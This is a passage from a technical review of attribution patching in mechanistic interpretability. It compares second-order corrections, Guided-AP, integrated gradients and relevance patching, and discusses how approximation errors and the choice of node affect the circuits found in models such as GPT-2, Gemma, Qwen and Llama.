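score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M(a) · δ|

A score near 0 means the omitted term is small compared with the estimate, and a score of 1 means it is just as large. They suggest setting a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 and flagging components that score above it.

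Here is how the score and the correction work for a SiLU neuron when the metric is the neuron's output:

| Patch | True change | Gradient estimate | Score | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0.5 | +0.311 | +0.250 | 0.25 | +0.313 | +0.311 |
| 0 → 6 | +5.99 | +3.00 | 3.00 | +12.00 | +6.11 |
| −4 → 2 | +1.83 | −0.32 | 1.87 | −0.91 | +1.80 |
| 2 → −4 | −1.83 | −6.54 | 0.14 | −5.64 | −1.82 |

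In the first row, the score predicts the error almost exactly, and one step removes it. In the second row, one step overshoots, taking the estimate from half the true change to twice it. This happens because the curve bends most sharply at 0 and then straightens, but the correction is calculated as if it kept bending all the way to 6. Five steps reduce the error to 2%, and ten would reduce it to about 0.5%.

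In the last row, the estimate is 3.6 times too large, but the score is only 0.14 because the curve is almost straight at 2, where the method measures the curvature. The score can therefore miss an inflated neuron, as a check for small gradients does. Zhang and Wang prove that the score tracks the error closely only when the remainder is small compared with the quadratic term. For this patch, their limit on the remainder is about 12 times the quadratic term.

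Five steps work well in all four rows, but averaging gradients at midpoints does at least as well with less computation. With the same bound L on the rate at which curvature changes, the midpoint rule with n gradients has an error of at most L‖δ‖³/(24n²). When n = 2K, both methods use the same number of backward passes, and this error bound is 16 times smaller than the one for the multi-step correction.

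### Measured gains

Zhang and Wang measured how much one step reduced the median error at each kind of site:

| Site | Models | Median error before | Median error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Four models | 4.1–7.4% | 0.5–1.3% | 72–90% |
| Pre-activation | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B | 32.8–35.4% | 11.7–15.6% | 56–67% |
| Post-activation | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B | 4.3–6.2% | 4.0–6.1% | 2–7% |
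| Residual stream | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M | 42.1–45.4% | 13.6–14.2% | 66–70% |
| Whole MLP output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% | 68% |

For ranking plain neurons, switching from pre-activations to post-activations reduces error more than the correction does, and it takes no extra computation. The correction greatly reduces the error at pre-activations, but 12–16% remains, compared with 4–6% for an uncorrected post-activation estimate. The correction is more useful for whole layers and residual-stream vectors, where no such alternative exists.

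The results varied much more on the five heads with the largest true effects. The errors below are again given as a share of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
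| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Not run |

On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches too large for a quadratic approximation. Adding third derivatives to the single step did not fix the problem, but taking three or more smaller steps did. On the same task and model, a single step still reduced the median error over all heads by 36% when the replacement activations came from another prompt, and by 50% when they were zeros. These patches differ from those in the table, but the results suggest that a correction can help most heads while distorting the few that matter most.

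For this model and task, the error levels off above zero after about ten steps. Errors on the factual tasks are still above 30% with five steps. As with integrated gradients, most of the remaining error probably comes from something other than curvature.

The second-order method with five steps and integrated gradients with ten steps both use ten backward passes per component. With the same number of passes, the two methods tied on seven of nine model–task pairs. The second-order method did better on the other two, both on the indirect-object task, by 0.3 percentage points in GPT-2 small and 0.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The gap on the greater-than task in GPT-2 was much larger, but it counts as a tie because it varied too much between prompts to be statistically significant.

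Zhang and Wang also report that on Pythia-410M, their method with five steps has an error of 18.0%, while integrated gradients has an error of 18.5% and uses 3.5 times as much compute. But with only ten steps, integrated gradients uses the same amount of compute as their method and has a slightly lower error.

### Does the correction contain interactions?

The speed of the correction depends on processing all components together, and this changes what it measures. Zhang and Wang define the correction for component i as

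½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ

where Hᵢᵢ contains only second derivatives with respect to that component. In their description of the computation, however, the second backward pass covers all components at once, and each component's correction comes from its own coordinates of the result. Those coordinates give

½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, summed over all other components j

The extra sum consists of interactions with the other components, and selecting one component's coordinates doesn't remove it.

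In the earlier example, a pure product goes from 1 × 1 to 3 × 3. Changing either factor alone raises the product by 2, and attribution patching computes this isolated effect exactly. The isolated correction is zero because the product is linear in each factor. The combined calculation adds ½ × 2 × 1 × 2 = 2 to each score, so both become 4. These scores add up to the joint effect of 8, but each is twice the isolated effect.

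In real models, the interactions can be much larger than the isolated term. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B on the indirect-object task, Zhang and colleagues divided the root of the summed squares of a head's interactions by the size of its own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 in a group of 32 heads and 77.2 with all 1,152.

Given such ratios, the accuracy and the runtime that Zhang and Wang report may come from different calculations. Their large reductions in error for single heads suggest that they isolated the heads, since these reductions would be surprising if interactions dominated the corrections. For one test on a circuit benchmark, they state that they used "exact isolated-edge scores". But 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components is only plausible if they processed the components together.

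The same question applies to their results for Llama-3.1-8B. They treat ten-step integrated gradients as infeasible there because it takes too much compute. Five second-order steps for each head would need just as many backward passes, yet they report five-step results for three tasks.

There are two ways to remove the interactions. One is to compute a separate product for each component, setting all the other patch differences to zero. The other is to multiply each component's patch difference by a random sign, +1 or −1, and average the results over many sets of signs. This cancels the interactions on average and leaves the isolated terms.

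The noise cancels so slowly that, with a ratio of 77.2, a researcher would need about 77², or 6,000, products just to make it as small as the median head's own term. Separate products for all 1,152 heads would take less computation and contain no noise.

But computing separate Hessian-vector products gives up the main advantage of the method Nanda proposed, because each product takes a forward pass and two backward passes, which is more computation than an exact measurement needs. Zhang and colleagues found that one product took about as long as 15 exact measurements in Qwen3-8B. They ran the measurements in batches of 16 and the products one at a time, so better software could narrow the gap.

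### What the reliability score detects

Zhang and Wang tested whether the score could find estimates that were off by more than 50%, using 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.70, which means that a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components. Those included 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. These rates imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, compared with 3% of those not flagged. A low score is therefore good evidence that an estimate is sound. Most flagged estimates were also sound, so a high score mainly shows that an estimate needs checking.

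When components were split into quarters by patch difference or by true effect, the score worked much worse in the lowest quarter than in the others. In each of the other quarters, the AUC was above 0.97 for every model tested. This seems inconsistent with the SiLU neuron that went from 2 to −4 and got a low score despite a large error. Perhaps few of the neurons in these tests moved that far.

Correcting only the flagged components gave modest gains in the median error:

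| Model | Components flagged (score above 0.3) | Reduction in median error |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.0% | 30.1% |

The error on the most important heads is a better test than a median, which changes little when most components stay the same. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, correcting the heads with scores above 0.1 achieved 91% of the possible gain with 26% of the compute, by Zhang and Wang's calculation.

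This saving leaves out the computation needed for the score, which already contains the quadratic term. A researcher who has scored every component can correct each one with a single addition. Flagging saves computation only if the next step is more computationally intensive, such as a multi-step correction or activation patching.

When an estimate is flagged as unreliable, activation patching is the safer next step, because the correction may not fix it. One head in GPT-2 small had a true effect of 0.77 on the indirect-object task but an estimated effect of 0.17. Its score of 1.32 correctly flagged the estimate as unreliable, but the correction raised the estimate only to 0.40.

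### Guided-AP

Zhang and colleagues proposed Guided-AP in October 2026. It relies on three patterns they had found in the errors: a few components account for most of the error, many errors on one prompt have the same sign, and a component's errors recur across prompts. An exact measurement replaces one estimate with the true effect, and the error it reveals can help correct other estimates.

For a single prompt, they allowed 256 exact measurements for each MLP layer:

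1. Compute the attribution-patching estimates for all neurons in the layer, sort them by size and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Measure eight randomly chosen neurons from each group, 64 in total.
3. Calculate the median error of these 64 estimates.
4. Measure the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median error to the estimate of every neuron not yet measured.

For example, if five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03, so an unmeasured neuron with an estimate of 0.10 gets a corrected score of 0.13. The mean is 0.20, and adding it would make most estimates worse. In the experiments, the median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

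The sample has to represent ordinary neurons. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error of the highest-ranked neurons and applied it to the rest, the total error increased in eight of the nine combinations and nearly doubled on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-9B.

Their main baseline, verification, follows Kramár and colleagues in running activation patching on the components with the largest estimates. Guided-AP reduced the mean absolute error by the following amounts compared with verification for the same running time:

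| Model | Indirect object | Factual completion | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The Gemma results cover 100 prompts per task and three layers. The Qwen results cover fewer prompts, with only ten for the indirect-object task in Qwen3-32B.

The gains depend partly on numerical precision. When the researchers recalculated the true effects with a more precise final step but kept the same corrections, the gains in Gemma fell to 10–23%. Every measured effect subtracts the same base-run metric, so a rounding error in that metric shifts all the effects equally and becomes part of the median. When the researchers also used the more precise step for the 256 measurements, the gains rose back to 16–25%. Rounding can therefore distort the correction, but it doesn't explain all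 of the shared error.

The shared shift hardly helps in finding important neurons. Adding the same number to all unmeasured estimates doesn't change their order, though it can change their ranking by absolute value when their signs differ. Verification and Guided-AP both found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. The shift is more useful for totals over thousands of neurons, where small errors with the same sign add up.

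The correction also works less well when the errors don't share a sign. In Gemma, at least three quarters of a layer's errors had the same sign in only 43–51% of cases. If the errors centre on zero, the shift doesn't help, and the 64 sampled measurements would have been better used on highly ranked neurons.

### Comparison with patching the top candidates

Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods directly on 30 prompts per task in Gemma-2-9B. Error is the total absolute error divided by the total absolute effect, and times are in seconds per layer.

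| Method | Indirect object: error, time | Factual: error, time | Agreement: error, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47%, 0.3 s | 1.83%, 0.3 s | 1.40%, 0.3 s |
| Verification | 1.29%, 2.6 s | 1.73%, 1.3 s | 0.91%, 1.7 s |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32%, 18.7 s | 1.76%, 18.7 s | 1.03%, 18.8 s |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31%, 169 s | 1.76%, 169 s | 0.93%, 170 s |
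| Integrated gradients on 256 neurons, eight steps | 1.31%, 147 s | 1.76%, 147 s | 0.92%, 146 s |
| Guided-AP | 0.95%, 2.7 s | 1.23%, 1.3 s | 0.72%, 1.6 s |
| Activation patching of all 14,336 neurons | 0%, 125 s | 0%, 53 s | 0%, 69 s |

The second-order correction was slower than verification on every task and slightly less accurate. With five steps, correcting 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. Adding steps helped little because most of the remaining error came from neurons outside the selected 256. Guided-AP does better because it corrects all the neurons.

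These results don't rule out the second-order correction for other uses. Zhang and colleagues timed their own implementation, and the method is least useful for single neurons. If the goal is to estimate joint effects, the interactions in the combined calculation may even be desirable.

Whether Guided-AP is worth using depends on how much error the researcher can accept. If 2% is acceptable, plain attribution patching is usually enough. For an error of 1% in Gemma, the better method varied by task:

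- On the indirect-object task, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer, while verification needed 2,416 measurements and 16.4 seconds.
- On subject-verb agreement, verification reached the target with 32 measurements in 0.4 seconds. Guided-AP took 1.3 seconds.
- On factual completion, Guided-AP's error was 1.2%, so it missed the target. Verification needed 5,664 measurements and 21.8 seconds.

In Qwen3-32B, verification took 6 to 15 times as long to reach the error that Guided-AP achieved.

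### Correcting averages over many prompts

For a large set of prompts, Guided-AP can use earlier measurements instead of new ones. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts for each task. They then added each measured head's mean error to its average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Only 13% and 18% of heads, respectively, received a correction, so a small group of heads must have caused most of the error.

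On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same procedure increased the error by 52%. A correction improves an average only if it has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice as large. If a head's average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 reduces its size to 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 increases it to 0.15. Corrections can be too large because the researchers measured heads on prompts where the heads' estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. Sampling prompts at random for each head would avoid this bias but use more measurements on heads with little effect.

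On subject-verb agreement, the corrections had no clearly established benefit in either model. Where they did help, they were projected to offset the computation used for the initial measurements after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For 100 prompts, verification was better in every setting.

Zhang and colleagues also tried learned selection, which uses past errors to decide which heads to measure on each new prompt. With 16 measurements per prompt and a projected 10,000 prompts, it reduced the error by 12% on the indirect-object task in Qwen3-8B but increased it by 29% on the same task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For 1,000 prompts, verification was significantly better than learned selection in 108 of 120 comparisons and never significantly worse.

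## How do the errors change the circuits that are found?

An approximation error changes a circuit only if it moves a component across the cutoff. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching and activation patching select different heads almost entirely because attribution patching underestimates the effect of one head. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of node seems to matter more than the attribution method. Circuits are about 100 times smaller when the nodes are post-activations instead of coordinates of the MLP output. Even exact scores wouldn't guarantee a good circuit, because they measure each component's effect separately and don't capture the joint effects that a circuit depends on.

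### Errors that leave the circuit intact

Suppose a circuit has room for three of these five components:

| Component | True effect | Every estimate halved | Only B underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Circuit | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, C, D |

Halving every estimate gives a total error of 15, but the circuit found is still correct. Underestimating B alone gives a total error of only 5, but the circuit then includes D instead of B.

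A uniform scale error can change the circuit if the researcher keeps every component above a fixed score instead of a fixed number of components. With a threshold of 5, A, B and C are kept based on their true effects, but only A is kept based on the halved estimates. In their study of state capitals, Arora and colleagues kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5% of the summed top five logits.

Real errors rarely scale every edge score by the same factor. Syed and colleagues suggested that the scores were all about twice as large as they should be, which would leave the ranking unchanged. But their line fitted the scores poorly, so the factor must vary between edges.

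The size of the error also depends on the kind of component, with a median of 4–7% for attention heads and 46% for whole MLP outputs. If the errors for MLPs mostly have the same sign, a ranking that mixes heads and MLPs will include too many MLPs or too few, even if the order within each kind is right.

Sometimes a correction removes most of the error but barely changes the ranking, because the ranking was already nearly correct. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 sparse-autoencoder features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The second-order correction reduced the mean absolute error by 81.5% in one layer and 85.5% in the other. But the uncorrected estimates already correlated with the true effects at 0.9996 or higher, so the strongest features must have been nearly in the right order.

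### Head L4H11

The head mentioned earlier with a true effect of 0.77 and an estimate of 0.17 is L4H11, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. Activation patching ranks it 7th among the model's 144 heads on the indirect-object task. Attribution patching ranks it 27th, and the one-step second-order correction moves it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang measured how many of the true top heads each method finds, using 50 prompts:

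| Heads kept | Attribution patching | One-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 90% |
| 15 | 93% | 100% |
| 20 | 95% | 100% |
| 26 | 96% | 100% |

When the circuit keeps 15, 20 or 26 heads, attribution patching misses exactly one head. It must be L4H11, because that head is among the true top seven but has an estimated rank of 27. Keeping 27 heads, one more than the known circuit has, would have included it. When the circuit keeps ten heads, attribution patching misses L4H11 and one other head, and the correction recovers only the other head.

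The paper presents L4H11 as an example of a broader pattern in which attribution patching underestimates heads with large patch differences. These overlaps provide little support for that pattern, because no other head is missing from the larger circuits. They also count heads, so they don't measure how much of the behaviour a circuit loses without L4H11.

The problem doesn't show up in Kendall's τ, a measure of the whole ranking. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.568 for attribution patching and 0.567 after the correction.

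Zhang and Wang call L4H11 a duplicate-token head, which detects repeated words. But the diagonal attention pattern they show fits a head that attends to the previous token, which is how Wang and colleagues classified it. In either role, its output passes through several later heads before it affects the answer. Nanda expected gradient estimates to be least reliable for heads in this position.

### Recovering heads on other tasks

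On the greater-than task, the overlaps with the true top heads were lower. These figures appear to be averages over 200 prompts:

| Method | GPT-2 small: top 5, 10, 20 | Pythia-410M: top 5, 10, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 70.1%, 51.7%, 49.1% | 76.0%, 63.4%, 49.8% |
| One-step correction | 72.5%, 52.4%, 49.1% | 80.4%, 65.0%, 51.0% |
| Five-step correction | 83.2%, 59.4%, 53.8% | 79.6%, 64.8%, 51.3% |
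| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 73.0%, 52.4%, 49.4% | 80.0%, 64.4%, 51.0% |
| GIM | 68.2%, 49.7%, 46.8% | 69.7%, 55.9%, 42.9% |

The largest gain over attribution patching is 13 percentage points for the top five heads in GPT-2 small, or about two thirds of a head per prompt.

Every method finds only about half of the top 20 heads. Integrated gradients and the five-step correction do no better, although they should come close to a single head's exact effect, so curvature is unlikely to explain most of the misses. A more likely reason is that the task depends mainly on MLPs in GPT-2, which leaves many heads with tiny, nearly equal effects that a little noise can reorder. An overlap percentage counts a swap between two such heads the same as missing an important one.

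Attribution patching does worse on factual completion, where it found only 31% of the true top five heads in Pythia-410M, 46% in Llama-3.1-8B and 47% in Gemma-2-2B. Second-order correction and integrated gradients both leave large errors on these tasks, so there is little reason to expect either to fix the rankings.

### Sparse neuron circuits in Llama 3.1

Researchers have generally believed that circuits made of neurons would be too large to be useful, because a model may spread one concept over many neurons. Many of them therefore use sparse-autoencoder features as nodes. Arora and colleagues tested this belief on subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence patterns:

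| Prompt | Correct next word |
|---|---|
| The parents | are |
| The athlete that the managers | like |
| The athlete that the managers like | does |
| The secretaries near the cars | have |

The source prompt changes the relevant noun from singular to plural or the reverse, and the metric is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. The researchers tested the circuits on 40 pairs of prompts that they had not used to choose the nodes.

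When every kind of node was first scored with ten-step integrated gradients, circuits of post-activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, and the factor was similar in Gemma-2-2B. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Switching to relevance patching closed this gap. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with 458,752 neurons at each token position.

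The comparison between kinds of node came out the same way when the researchers scored neurons without a source prompt, using zero as the baseline.

The figure of 200 covers only part of the computation. When the nodes are MLP neurons, the test ablates only neurons, so all the attention heads keep running. The prompts are also very regular, with the important words in the same positions each time. A circuit for more varied text might need many more neurons.

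### The node or the method?

Most of the earlier belief seems to have come from the choice of node, since the hundredfold difference appeared with the attribution method held fixed. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders used the MLP output as the neuron baseline. In Llama 3.1 8B, that output has 4,096 coordinates, each combining contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer. Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the output, which typically affects most of the coordinates. Reproducing one neuron's contribution can therefore require thousands of output nodes.

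This difference isn't an approximation error. Write W for the output weights, G for the gradient of the metric at the MLP output and δh for the changes in the post-activations. Attribution patching gives the same total for the layer with either choice of node:

sum over neurons = (WᵀG) · δh = G · (W δh) = sum over output coordinates

Only the division of this total among the nodes changes. The same nonlinear steps follow both sites, so the curvature of the later layers affects the attributions whichever site is used.

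The distribution of scores suggests why the division matters. Arora and colleagues found that scores for post-activations were more spread out than scores for output coordinates, with more extreme values, so a few high-scoring nodes could account for more of the effect. The top-scoring post-activations were also distributed fairly evenly across the layers, while the top-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

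How much the attribution method contributed is less clear. Relevance patching selected better neuron circuits than the one version of integrated gradients the study tested. But the study didn't compare any of the scores with activation patching, so it doesn't show whether relevance patching's estimates were more accurate. It also didn't test plain attribution patching on neurons, so a single ordinary gradient might have done just as well.

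Both meanings of "neuron" are still in use. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library in which an "MLP neuron" is by default one coordinate of the MLP's input or output. Users have to change a setting to get post-activations. Two studies that report neuron circuits could therefore be using different definitions, and the choice of definition made a hundredfold difference in Llama.

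### Edges between neurons

Arora and colleagues also tested edges. They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gives up to about 500,000 possible edges, and compared two versions of relevance patching:

- The total effect of one neuron on another includes paths through other neurons in between.
- The direct effect excludes those paths, by blocking the gradient at the MLPs in between.

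Direct effects produced the best circuits, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. The paper reports this as 10% of the candidate edges, but 100,000 is 20% of the 500,000 candidates. Total effects and integrated gradients with blended inputs both did worse.

Double counting may explain the advantage of direct effects. Suppose neuron A raises neuron C's activation by 0.2 directly and by 1.0 through neuron B. Scored by total effect, the edge from A to C gets 1.2. But if the circuit keeps this edge and leaves out the edges from A to B and from B to C, only the 0.2 remains. Scored by direct effect, the edge gets 0.2, which matches what it contributes in the test.

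If a neuron's own score is too low to make the initial selection of 1,000, none of its edges become candidates, so no edge method can find them, even if some of them are important.

### Two scores on the MIB benchmark

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the public Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Its nodes are attention heads and whole MLPs, and edges outside a circuit carry their source-run values. The performance ratio is the average faithfulness over circuits of all sizes, and the model distance is the average absolute difference between faithfulness and 1. If faithfulness is 1.4 for half of the sizes and 0.6 for the other half, the ratio is 1, but the distance is 0.4. Researchers usually treat a higher ratio as better, even above 1.

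Zhang and Wang select edges by signed score for the performance ratio and by absolute score for the model distance, so the two metrics can also use different circuits. A helpful edge given the wrong sign falls near the bottom of the signed ranking but may keep its place in the absolute ranking.

Arora and colleagues reported model distances for Llama 3.1, where lower is better:

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
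|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Relevance patching | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, interpolated activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Random edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

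The paper's main text calls relevance patching the best method on this benchmark, but it ties with plain edge attribution on average. Each method is better on two of the five tasks, and they are equal on the fifth. Relevance patching also had a slight advantage in this comparison, because the table reports its best-performing variant. Scoring nodes instead of edges increases the average distance from 0.08 to 0.45, much more than any change of gradient does.

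Zhang and Wang tested their multi-step correction on six other combinations of model and task. Each cell gives the performance ratio and then the model distance.

| Model and task | Edge attribution patching | EAP-IG, blended inputs | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 1.19, 0.035 | 1.83, 0.032 | 2.24, 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 0.27, 0.041 | 1.64, 0.019 | 1.76, 0.018 |
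| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86, 0.086 | 1.15, 0.070 | 1.33, 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 1.28, 0.045 | 3.29, 0.054 | 2.15, 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47, 0.071 | 1.58, 0.078 | 1.97, 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC Easy | 1.43, 0.037 | 1.60, 0.043 | 1.94, 0.017 |

The five-step correction had a higher ratio than plain edge attribution in all six cases and a smaller distance in five. The distances were already small, though, and the average fell only from 0.052 to 0.032.

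More accurate scores for single edges don't always produce better circuits. A one-step correction usually improves these scores, but it gave a worse model distance than plain edge attribution on two of the three Gemma tasks. On the indirect-object task in Gemma, EAP-IG had by far the highest ratio, although it doesn't measure the isolated effect of an edge.

The two studies ran the benchmark on different models, so these results don't show whether relevance patching or multi-step correction finds better circuits.

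### From heads and whole MLPs to neurons

These benchmark results may not hold for neurons, because the second-order correction removes most of the large error for whole MLP outputs but almost none of the much smaller error for post-activations. A correction that improves circuits of heads and MLPs may therefore improve circuits of neurons very little.

The effect of errors also depends on the number of candidates. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and few are likely to score very close to the cutoff. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at each position, and thousands may have nearly equal scores. Even tiny errors can then swap many neurons near the cutoff in or out of the circuit, though each swap changes the behaviour very little.

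Relevance patching clearly helped to find neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 but only tied with plain edge attribution on the benchmark. The neuron experiments compared it only with integrated gradients on activations, which it also beats on the benchmark, with an average distance of 0.08 against 0.16. Its better result on neurons may therefore come from the weaker baseline rather than from a special advantage for neurons. Testing plain attribution patching on the same neurons would show which explanation is right.

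### When exact scores select the wrong circuit

Activation patching can itself lead to a poor circuit. In the earlier example, three heads each raise a SiLU neuron's pre-activation by 2, and together they move it from −4 to 2:

| Heads patched | Change in the neuron's output |
|---|---|
| One | −0.17 |
| Two | +0.07 |
| Three | +1.83 |

Suppose the metric is the neuron's output plus the contribution of a fourth component. Patching the three heads and the fourth component together raises the metric by 2.13. The exact isolated effects are +0.30 for the fourth component and −0.17 for each head. A researcher choosing a three-node circuit by these effects would pick the fourth component and any two heads. That circuit raises the metric by only 0.37, or 17% of the total, while the three heads would produce 86%.

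The ranking changes if the researcher starts with the neuron on and patches it off. Setting any one head to its inactive value lowers the neuron's output by 1.76, so all three heads rank above the fourth component.

Starting from the active run, however, misses components that have backups, such as the heads that copy the right name in the indirect-object task. Measuring effects in both directions would reveal more of the important components, but some circuits contain combinations of components that no single patch can detect in either direction.

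A score that deviates from a component's isolated effect can select a better circuit. When all three heads move together, integrated gradients gives each +0.61, so all three rank above the fourth component. A better circuit is therefore weak evidence that a method has reduced the approximation error.

### Do different methods and prompts give the same circuit?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits across six tasks and five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers kept the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. A task's circuit was the set of nodes kept for at least half of its prompts. They did this with both EAP-IG and relevance patching, once for heads and MLP blocks and once for individual neurons.

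The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of nodes they share divided by the number of nodes in at least one of them. For the same task, the EAP-IG and relevance-patching circuits had an average index of 0.23 when the nodes were attention heads and MLP blocks, and 0.16 when they were neurons. If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.23 means that 37% of each circuit's nodes are also in the other.

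By comparison, the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56. Changing the attribution method therefore changed these circuits more than changing the task did. One reason is that EAP-IG selected mostly MLP blocks, which made up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits in the two Gemma models.

The study didn't determine which method was closer to activation patching. This would be feasible to check for heads and MLP blocks, because the models have at most 1,188 of them and patching each one takes one forward pass per prompt pair. The check could also show whether EAP-IG selects so many MLP blocks because they matter most or because its errors raise their ranking.

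Agreement is much better at the top of the rankings. *Beyond Patching* proposes a method that doesn't need source prompts. It computes gradients with respect to the model's weights on five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts, then ranks heads by how strongly they contribute to the directions those gradients share. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, as did EAP-IG's top ten, although the two methods have little in common.

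The paper was motivated by earlier findings that different source prompts for the same task lead to systematically different circuits. Some of this variation is real, because the source prompt determines which information the patch changes. The paper's evaluation uses pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, so the new method can find a circuit without choosing a source prompt, but testing the circuit still requires one.

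How consistent circuits are between prompts also depends on the kind of node. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the task circuit found with EAP-IG covered a median of 88.6% of an individual prompt's circuit when the nodes were heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were neurons. With relevance patching, the medians were 78.4% and 4.5%.

The low figures for neurons don't necessarily conflict with the 200-neuron circuits in Llama 3.1. The top 10% of neurons in these models is about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, most of which probably have scores too small to rank reliably. Consistency was still much lower for neurons than for heads and MLP blocks when only the top 1% were used, but that is still over 2,000 neurons. The agreement prompts were also more uniform than many of the tasks in this study.

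### What a high faithfulness score can hide

Faithfulness is usually averaged over prompts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 1.6 on half of the prompts and 0.4 on the other half, and the full model's behaviour is equally strong on both halves, the average is a perfect 1. Errors can also cancel within one prompt when the circuit omits some components that help the right answer and others that hurt it.

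The score also depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the ablation method reversed the ranking of circuit-finding methods. Their library therefore reports results for several types of ablation. It also checks whether a circuit does better than random circuits of the same size and whether a new sample of prompts produces a similar circuit.

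Even a circuit that passes these checks may not be specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this by ablating each circuit and measuring the fall in accuracy on its own task and on the others. The table gives the extra damage, in percentage points, that a task suffers when its own circuit is ablated instead of another task's:

| Nodes | EAP-IG | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
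| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. These circuits had still passed a test of necessity on most tasks, because ablating them did more damage than ablating the same number and type of randomly chosen components. Much of each circuit probably consists of components that the model uses for many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

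*Beyond Patching* found a similar division among the heads of GPT-2 small. Nine heads in the first three layers contributed to all twelve tasks it studied. The seven heads it classed as specific to the indirect-object task were in later layers and helped only on that task. Six of them belong to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, so a circuit can include task-specific parts even if most of its effect comes from shared ones.

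Neurons gave much more specific circuits, but not on every task. Ablating the neuron circuit for the indirect-object task left accuracy on that task unchanged, which fits the earlier finding that the task depends mainly on attention heads. High attribution scores alone therefore don't show that the selected neurons are necessary.
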